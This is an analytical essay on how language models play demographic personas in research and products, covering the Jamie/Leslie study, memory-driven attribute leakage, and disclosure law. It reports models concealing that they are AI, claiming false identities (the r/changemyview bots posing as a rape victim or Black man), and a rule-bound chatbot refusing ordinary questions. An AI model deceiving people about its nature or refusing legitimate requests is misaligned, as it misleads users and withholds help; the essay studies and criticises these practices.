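Fang and colleagues did not test a chatbot that admits to being one and also states demographics, such as being a white woman on a low income. They ruled this combination out "to prevent uncanniness". The declared chatbot therefore differs from the open "human" both in what it claims to be and in whether it states demographics. Only the private "human", which also states no demographics, is a suitable comparison for measuring the effect of admitting to being a chatbot.

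The 27 combinations of settings they report do not include Leslie's instruction. Including it doubles the number to 54, averaging fewer than two and a half conversations each.

The open introductions were also unnatural. In the conversation about solar panels, Jamie's first message gives its age range, gender, income bracket, education, party and ethnicity before getting to the topic. Few people would start a conversation with a stranger by giving their income bracket. None of the five automated measures checked whether the speakers followed their disclosure instructions, so the study compares speakers by what they were told to do, whether or not they did it. If some Leslies revealed what they were told to hide, the comparison would understate the effect of hiding it.

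### What a self-introduction changes

Stating an attribute is an experimental treatment because it can affect both speakers. When Leslie introduces itself, its attributes appear in the conversation as well as in its prompt, and both influence what it writes next. Lutz and colleagues suggest that explicit descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger stereotypes more than names do, because training data may connect such descriptions more directly with claims about the group. Jamie may also adjust its arguments to the attributes Leslie states, and Leslie then responds to the adjusted arguments. Two Leslies with identical attributes can therefore have quite different conversations if only one introduces itself.

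Fang and colleagues found that the sentiment of messages did not vary significantly with Leslie's demographics, whether Leslie stated them, or how much the two speakers' demographics differed. However, sentiment is a crude measure of unequal treatment, because a chatbot could recommend a new car to one person and a bus pass to another in equally positive language.

They also listed the most frequent words in Jamie's messages about electric cars, using only conversations in which Leslie introduced itself. Jamie seemed to use "sustainable" and "transition" more with Democrats than with Republicans, but they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The lists must be based on very few conversations. Two-thirds of all the conversations had a set topic, a third of those should have been about electric cars, and about half of the Leslies had to introduce themselves:

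$$131 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 15.$$

These 15 or so conversations were divided among supporters of five parties, so one talkative Democrat could have produced the difference.

Even if the difference is real, Jamie may have been repeating the word "sustainability" after a Democratic Leslie brought it up, rather than reacting to the party label. The analysis left out conversations with Democrats who hid their party, which would help distinguish the two explanations. In the study with people, who had no instruction to announce their party, Jamie's most frequent words were very similar across demographic groups. That fits the idea that Jamie was reacting to labels, although the human participants also differed from Leslie in many other ways.

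### Revealing a little at a time

People usually mention personal details when they become relevant, which neither of Leslie's instructions allows for. Letting the model decide does not solve this, because simulated users tend to volunteer too much, as the realsim comparison showed. Which details become relevant also depends on the topic, and simulated users may not bring up the same topics as people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, and had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated users discussed different topics from the people and were far more like one another than the people were.

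Telling a model to reveal details gradually may not help either. In *SpokenUS* (2026), a small voice model played a customer and was told to give only one or two details of its request per turn. The instruction had almost no effect. The model gave no new details after the fifth turn, whereas people and a simulator trained on human dialogues kept adding them throughout the conversation.

A persona seems to work better when it has a background it does not have to reveal. In *PersonaForge* (2026), removing simulated users' connected memories led them to reveal more of their information at the start, and their score for information growth fell from 0.80 to 0.58.

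A realistic simulation would also need to reflect who reveals what. A retired nurse might tell a chatbot her age but not her income, while a student might do the opposite.

### Stated and implied identity

A conversation partner can guess someone's demographics without being told. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models, implies a person's religion by mentioning that they pray namaz, the Muslim daily prayer, and a person's age by mentioning wrinkles. Simulated people give similar hints. One who hides its ethnicity but keeps mentioning its "abuela", as many simulated Hispanic people do, still reveals it.

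*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested what a chatbot infers from such hints and whether an explicit statement overrides them. The study used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations. In each, the user said hello, with or without stating a demographic group, then made six requests related to food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

| | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics |
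|---|---|---|
| User states no group | Does the model assume a group anyway? | Does the model infer the stereotyped group? |
| User states a group | Does the model remember it? | Does a stereotype about another group override it? |

The chatbots were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small open models. To find out what each model inferred about the user's demographics, the researchers trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity. They also asked the model directly (for example, "What is my race?") and indirectly, by making requests for which the user's background mattered.

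The models largely retained stated groups when the topics were neutral, though OLMo's retention faded. When users stated no race but talked about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. But when users asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Llama's inference showed only indirectly, as when it described Korean street food and K-pop after being asked for a story about the user at a festival of their culture. A researcher who checks for leaks by asking the partner what it has inferred could therefore miss most of them.

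Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When white users talked about interests associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which the user's interests clashed with stereotypes of their stated gender. So a persona's partner can infer the wrong demographics even when the persona states them truthfully.

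These models are small and old, and real users rarely talk about six stereotyped interests in a row. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the information affects its replies.

Weeber and colleagues gave seven models information about a user's age, gender or race through names, explicit statements or earlier conversations, then compared their replies to requests for advice or help with writing. The average answers for each group were similar across cues, but the differences between groups varied, so a study's conclusions about bias could depend on the cue it used. Explicit statements produced larger differences than subtler cues did. A test in which every simulated person states its demographics may therefore exaggerate how differently a chatbot treats groups in ordinary use. However, Weeber and colleagues cite a parallel study by Tonneau and colleagues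 in which dialect, an unstated cue, was among the cues with the strongest effects.

### Separating what the persona knows from what the partner is told

Comparing conversations in which Leslie gives an introduction with conversations in which Leslie hides everything cannot show which speaker caused a difference. A better experiment would vary the two speakers' prompts separately. For example, the researcher could put Leslie's income in Jamie's system prompt as if it were a saved memory, without Leslie having mentioned it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used memory notes of this kind to tell models a user's race and gender.

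The table describes five versions of such an experiment, with invented results. In versions B and D, Leslie has instructions to hide its income.

| Version | Leslie's prompt has the income | Jamie's prompt has the income | Leslie states it | Jamie's messages that mention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 20% |
| B | Yes | No | No | 25% |
| C | No | Yes | No | 35% |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | 40% |
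| E | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |

Fang and colleagues' design compares only B with E, where the difference is 25 points. Version D splits this difference in two. Jamie's knowledge of the income accounts for 15 points (D minus B), and the other 10 (E minus D) come from Leslie stating the income, which may change what Leslie writes next. The 5 points between A and B show that Leslie's income affects Jamie even when nobody tells Jamie what it is, perhaps because Leslie's messages hint at it. Another version could give Jamie the wrong income to test whether Jamie relies more on the income given or on Leslie's messages.

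One difficulty with the design is that the model may invent an income for Leslie in A and C. Another is that in D, Jamie may mention an income Leslie never stated, and Leslie might reasonably ask how Jamie knew.

Versions A and C have a partial precedent. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, simulated 40 conversations in which two people shared a virtual room with a chatbot. Each person had four attributes that came up in the conversation and four that appeared only in a written profile. The model that wrote their lines was never given the profile-only attributes. The chatbot was given neither profile, one profile or both. When one person asked about the other, the chatbot Qwen3.6 mentioned at least one of the other's profile-only attributes in 45.3% of answers when it had both profiles, and in 3.3% when it had only the questioner's. With no profiles,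 it still did so in 5.4% of answers because some guesses happened to be right, and a version like A is needed to measure them.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues also told Qwen3.6 to use only what people had said aloud. On questions about attributes that appeared only in the profile, this instruction reduced the rate at which it mentioned them from 47.5% to 24.4%. A stricter rule reduced the rate to 8.8%, but the chatbot then refused to answer 22 of 39 questions about things people had already said. In version D, a researcher therefore could not rely on an instruction to stop Jamie from mentioning the income.

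### How an assumption becomes a recorded fact

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also draw information out of people. Kaneko and colleagues studied this with the 300 simulated users whose 24 attributes they had copied from ACS respondents. Each user made 80 requests to a chatbot, one per session. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models served as the chatbot.

After each session, the chatbot's model summarised what the user had said and added the summary to a record. In one setting, the chatbot could read this record during later sessions. In the other, it started each session with no memory, although summaries were still added to the record. Every five sessions, the model tried to infer all 24 attributes from the record.

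By the end, it inferred about 59% of the attributes correctly with memory and 53% without. These figures give less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income. Kaneko and colleagues call this share "leakage", which is broader than a leak as defined here because it includes attributes that users stated outright. They also ran a version in which they instructed users not to state any attribute and a program rejected messages that did. The figures fell to 53.5% with memory and 48% without, so most of the correct inferences did not depend on explicit statements.

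The difference between the two settings came from a feedback loop. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts at work, and the summary records it. In a later session, the chatbot gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user accepts this and adds a new detail, which is also added to the summary for the chatbot to use.

The timing supports this explanation. In the opening messages of later sessions, before the chatbot replied, users gave the value of an attribute about equally often with memory (21.2% of messages) and without (20.5%). After the chatbot replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without. For ten sessions, Kaneko and colleagues then had a model delete anything that mentioned or assumed certain attributes from the chatbot's replies. The number of attributes that users stated for the first time fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000. This reduction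 was 2.3 times what the effect on the user's next message alone would predict, which suggests that each mention also led to later ones.

Wrong assumptions can enter the record in the same way. If a chatbot wrongly assumes that a user owns a home while answering a question about curtains, the user may not correct it. The summaries were supposed to contain only what users had said. But when the chatbot repeated a wrong value from an earlier session and the user did not correct it, the value appeared in the new summary 65% of the time. In 46% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong value the next time it inferred the user's attributes. Such errors appeared in only about 3% of the chatbot's replies with memory.

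Disclosure therefore depends partly on how the chatbot behaves. If simulated people with identical personas talk to two chatbots, only one of which has a memory, they will probably reveal different amounts about themselves to each.

### What a refusal reveals

A user can try to stop the loop by declining to discuss an attribute, but a refusal can itself be a leak. Suppose that 8% of people have no health insurance. When a chatbot asks about insurance, 30% of them refuse to answer, compared with 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 24 uninsured and 92 insured people refuse, so the probability that someone who refuses is uninsured is

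$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.30}{0.08 \times 0.30 + 0.92 \times 0.10}=\frac{0.024}{0.116}\approx 21\%.$$

The refusal raises the probability that the person is uninsured from 8% to about 21%, even though they have said nothing about insurance. A refusal would reveal nothing only if insured and uninsured people refused equally often. But nearly four in five people who refuse are insured, so a chatbot that treats a refusal as an admission of being uninsured will usually be wrong.

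Kaneko and colleagues found the same three-to-one ratio among simulated users who all had instructions not to state their attributes. When the chatbot mentioned or assumed something about health insurance, 21% of uninsured users declined to discuss it, compared with 7% of insured users. The model guessed "uninsured" more often after a refusal. Its guesses were correct for 41% of uninsured users, up from 27% without a refusal, but its accuracy for insured users fell from 90% to 71%. The pattern was similar for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income. Telling every Leslie to hide its demographics therefore does not guarantee that every group will refuse equally often.

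The simulated users chose when to refuse, so the results are associations and do not prove that refusing changed the guesses. Kaneko and colleagues point out that the results also reflect what Claude Sonnet 5 treats as sensitive. A real person without insurance might say so immediately, because finding affordable care could be why they started the conversation.

### Changing the chatbot's replies

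The most effective remedy was a short addition to the chatbot's instructions. It allowed the chatbot to use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred, but not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm any personal attribute unless the user raised it in the current conversation. Kaneko and colleagues compared this with a program that removed identifying details from users' messages before they reached the chatbot. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence with earlier sessions. The figures are averages for two of the four chatbots.

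| | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the added instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The instruction removed the extra leakage caused by memory while keeping most of the benefits. The model could still infer about half of users' attributes, so they were not anonymous. When a stronger model, Kimi K3, read the records of one of the two chatbots, the instruction's effect was no longer statistically significant.

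Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight people each had 30 chatbot sessions about matters in their own lives. The chatbot's memory alternated between on and off every five sessions, starting on for some participants and off for others. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight attributes, including age, income and occupation. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight for each person. For every participant, it first inferred more of these attributes correctly in sessions with memory than in sessions without it. If memory made no difference, the chance of this happening for all eight participants would be $(1/2)^8$, or about 0.4%.

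The participants also behaved somewhat like the simulated users. They left 80% of the chatbot's assumptions uncorrected in sessions with memory, compared with 89% for simulated users on the same schedule. However, they confirmed assumptions more often (11% against 2%), partly because a program blocked simulated users' messages that confirmed them. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of memory's effect in the population. The pilot also cannot test whether refusals reveal as much in people as in simulated users, because it did not cover health insurance and the researchers did not record the participants' true attributes.

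## When a model presents a demographic identity to real people

When Jamie pretends to be human in front of Leslie, it misleads nobody, because Leslie is another copy of GPT-4. When Jamie sends the same messages to a person, the pretence becomes a deception. A model that plays a human being can deceive people in three ways:

| What the model does | What the listener may believe | What harm may follow |
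|---|---|---|
| Conceals that it is a machine | A person is paying attention and means what they write | Misplaced trust, and confidences that the listener would not share with a machine |
| Claims a demographic identity | The speaker has lived as a member of the group | False testimony about the group, and stereotypes that seem to come from within it |
| Conceals an assigned identity that affects its messages | The speaker has no particular standpoint | The listener cannot allow for the slant |

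Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a chatbot with no persona can let customers think it is human, and one clearly labeled "AI" can still claim to be a Black mother. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, the declared chatbots said they were machines, but each still had an age, an income and a political party that it was instructed to hide.

Concealing Jamie's assigned identity may not be as harmless as a person keeping their politics private, because an experimenter picks Jamie's politics for the conversation. Fang and colleagues wrote that the attributes could help Jamie choose its standpoints and adjust its persuasion strategy. A listener who knew that a wealthy persona was recommending an expensive car might give the advice less weight.

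### Jamie and the 56 participants

In Fang and colleagues' second study, Jamie was a language model that talked to people while posing as human and keeping its demographics private. Its prompt came from the same template as in the first study, so Jamie apparently still had an age, an income and the other attributes, but it was not supposed to claim membership of any group.

Many participants realized that Jamie was not human because the replies arrived faster than anyone could type. They found the content and flow of the messages natural and human-like, so more of them might have been fooled if each reply had come after a short delay. Participants also gave high ratings on five-point scales, averaging 4.40 for rapport, 4.46 for their impression of Jamie and 4.42 for the quality of the conversation.

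The questionnaire asked whether Jamie had seemed to be a bot, but Fang and colleagues do not report how many people thought so, or whether those people rated Jamie differently. The average rapport rating of 4.40 therefore combines people who thought Jamie was human with people who thought Jamie was a chatbot. A designer would want to know the average for each group.

Readers also cannot tell why these Jamies assumed that participants had no money worries, because the article does not report which demographic attributes they were given. The assumption may have come from the persona if the prompt specified an income of over $200,000, but GPT-4's general tendencies are a likelier cause if it specified less than $15,000. The participants did not know that Jamie had been given any demographic attributes.

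The likely harm to participants was small. The conversation and questionnaire took about 20 minutes, and Fang and colleagues chose topics they considered suitable for research with people. Still, someone who explained to Jamie why they could not afford a car may have thought they were confiding in a person.

### When researchers may deceive participants

Wizard of Oz experiments have always depended on deception, and there is a reasonable case for it. People talk differently to machines than to other people, so designers who want to find out how people would treat a machine that does not exist yet need participants to believe that it does. The risk is usually low, an ethics committee can examine the plan beforehand, and the researchers can tell participants the truth in a debriefing afterwards.

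The first part of that case is much weaker when a language model plays the wizard. Kelley's participants believed they were using a machine when a person was answering, whereas Jamie's participants were talking to a machine that stood in for a future one, and the researchers encouraged them to believe it was a person. The researchers could truthfully have told them that they would talk to a prototype chatbot, which would also have produced the behaviour that designers of a persuasive chatbot need to know about. Fang and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues in which a chatbot's persuasiveness depended on whether it disclosed what it was, so results from a concealed chatbot may not carry over to one that discloses it.

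People who know they are talking to a chatbot may start testing it instead of conversing with it. A researcher can check this by telling only half of the participants. Fang and colleagues varied disclosure this way with Leslie but stopped doing so with people.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies the deception and no effective method without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive participants about anything reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

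The Common Rule, which covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, has similar requirements. A review committee can allow researchers to omit information from the consent form if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information later. Brief, harmless experiments with adults can be exempt from most of these rules, but if they involve deception, participants must agree beforehand to being unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose. The researchers could easily have arranged this for Jamie by stating in the consent form that they would withhold some facts about the chat partner until the end.

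Fang and colleagues worked mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, a company laboratory, so the Common Rule may not have applied to them. Their article mentions neither an ethics review nor a debriefing, though either may have taken place. The appendix they refer readers to for their ethical standards covers the risk that simulated data will mislead researchers, but does not discuss whether Jamie misled the participants.

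Debriefing corrects what a participant believes about one conversation, but people who take part in many online studies may still come to suspect every partner they meet there. When a model has spoken as a member of a group, the group's real members also have a stake in what it said, but nobody asked for their consent and they won't be debriefed.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

In late April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview told members that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on them. People on the forum, which has 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder, AI bots had written 1,783 comments there over four months without users noticing.

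Some of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and one as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, according to the moderators' post reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also used another AI to search for personal details in the posting histories of the people they were answering, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

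None of the users had agreed to take part. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them "as part of a disclosure step", Ho (2025) reports. The researchers said they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They also argued that the topic's importance justified breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

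According to The Express Tribune, Reddit banned the accounts, and Ben Lee, its top lawyer, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds. By 29 April, the company was making formal legal demands of the researchers. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

A comment that begins "As a Black man" offers evidence as well as an argument. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 10% or 30% of Black men oppose Black Lives Matter. If a Black man chosen at random says that he opposes it, the probability of the higher figure rises to

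$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 75\%.$$

A second such man raises it to 90%. A model instructed to write the comment will write it whichever figure is right, so the reader should have stayed at 50%. Real commenters are not a random sample either, but a careful reader would allow for that. Readers can't allow for invented witnesses, and one researcher can create as many as they need to support an argument. The testimony may also be wrong, since models often write about a group as outsiders imagine it.

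The researchers argued that persuasive AI is a threat and that somebody had to study it under realistic conditions. This is a serious argument for concealing that the commenters were machines, because people who know that a bot is trying to persuade them will be on their guard. It does not justify the false identities, which are a separate deception, because a bot can argue about policing or abuse without posing as a victim. The Decoder gives the highest success rate as 18%, for comments tailored to the reader's characteristics, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the claimed identities. The risk was also greater than in Fang and colleagues' study, because survivors of sexual violence could have read and answered the supposed rape victim's comments.

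### Liv

In 2023, Meta launched a set of AI characters, including Liv, whose Instagram profile described it as a "Proud black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Neowin's *Meta nukes 'Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller' AI account* reports that the profile also carried the words "AI managed by Meta" in grey. The profile gave Liv a demographic identity, but anyone who read the label knew that Liv was a machine.

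The profile attracted little attention until a Meta executive told the *Financial Times*, around the end of 2024, that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much like ordinary accounts. Karen Attiah, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, then asked Liv why its creators had not drawn on Black queer people. Liv replied that the team was "predominantly white" and had "zero Black creators", and later wrote that its existence "currently perpetuates harm", according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). Critics called the character "digital blackface as a service", meaning that a company was adopting a Black identity for profit.

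On 3 January 2025, Meta removed Liv and 27 other AI profiles. A spokesperson said the reason was a bug that had prevented people from blocking the accounts. Meta continued to plan for AI-generated content on its platforms.

Liv's replies are poor evidence, though some reports treated them as confessions. A chatbot usually has no reliable information about who built it, and Attiah's questions already contained the criticism that Liv went on to agree with. Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts* repeats Liv's statement that it changed its backstory to suit the ethnicity it perceived in the user, which calls for the same caution. Testing that claim would have required comparing the backstories Liv gave to many different users, and Meta ended that opportunity when it removed the profile.

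Readers had no reason to believe that Liv really had two children, but they could still believe that Black queer mothers had helped create the character, or that such mothers talk and think like Liv. Labeling the character as AI corrects neither belief. A candid label may even make the second more likely, if readers assume that a large company would do some research before presenting a group this way.

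### Asking a model whether it is human

People who suspect they are talking to a machine can ask, but a persona makes an honest answer less likely. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different system prompts. Most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when the prompt made them a helpful assistant. When it gave them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time, although none of these persona prompts included an instruction to lie. When a prompt forbade the model to say that it was AI, the disclosure rate fell below 1.5% in every model. Adding a rule to such a prompt that the model must always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

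Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity from questions about role. In their view, a model should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it may answer "Are you a woman?" in character, because a machine can perform a gender. That works well for someone who has chosen to talk to an AI character. But if someone believes the partner is a person, "Yes, I'm a woman" makes a false claim about the partner's life and confirms the mistaken belief that the partner is human. The people who read the supposed Black man's comments would have had to ask whether he was human to get a truthful answer, and they had no particular reason to ask.

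Most people don't ask directly whether they are talking to a machine. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether their partner was human. In 31% of the replies, people asked directly. Another 18% asked about the partner's life ("Are you married?"), 11% asked for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3% tried a trick such as telling the partner to ignore its instructions. Most of the rest did not try to find out. Fewer people asked directly in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence.

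Asking about a partner's life is a particularly weak way to tell a census-based persona from a real person. The persona's prompt may contain a marital status, an occupation and a birthplace, so the model can answer as readily as a person would.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The rate at which models admitted to being AI ranged from 8% to 92%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it in 66% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o did so in 86% and 13%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time with no role, but less than 5% of the time with the added sentence "Never say you are AI". Newer models may do better, but a researcher cannot assume so without testing them under the exact prompt the study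 will use.

Fang and colleagues told the model to pretend to be human and never break character, and these instructions resemble the prompts that suppressed disclosure most. A participant who asked Jamie outright whether it was an AI would probably not have got a truthful answer.

A model's false biography can mislead people who never ask whether they are talking to an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025), 16 openly available models answered questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Under neutral prompts, at least 99.8% of their answers disclosed that they were AI. When the prompt assigned them the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician, 36.2% did. Some models playing neurosurgeons described medical school and years of surgical training. Someone might follow medical advice because of that claimed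 training, just as a reader on r/changemyview might trust an account of abuse because a counsellor seemed to have written it.

Diep also found a partial remedy. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2% from a similar baseline. The model otherwise stayed in role. An experimenter who needs a simulated person to seem human at first could add such a line, so that most participants who ask get the truth, and then report how many asked.

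### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, but this duty still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content had a later date, 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

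Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), people must learn that their conversation partner is artificial. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a vague word such as "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions is not. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

This duty doesn't cover the age, gender or ethnicity that a chatbot claims. A character like Liv could comply by giving a clear enough notice and still describe itself as a Black mother. The rules on deepfakes cover images of people who could plausibly exist, so they could apply to realistic pictures of Liv and its children, but they too require only a label stating that the content is artificial. The Commission notes that a system can comply with Article 50 and still break other laws, so rules on consumer protection or manipulation might apply to some demographic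 claims.

California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone online about its "artificial identity" in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A person who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under this section, whatever else the bot claims to be. Most debates on r/changemyview involve neither a sale nor an election, and although Jamie recommended buying a car, nobody was selling one. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

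Under European law, the duty does not apply to conversations between two models, such as Jamie and Leslie, because no person takes part. The Act also excludes AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. For example, the European Commission says that researchers need not reveal the machine in an experiment on whether people can tell a talking machine from a human. The Act separately excludes testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out an unfinished product on real customers cannot rely on that exclusion.

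An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore fall outside Article 50 even today, if its bots existed only for research. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply. The ethics committee that reviews the plan would have most of the responsibility for the false identities. Data protection law would apply more directly to the search through users' posting histories.
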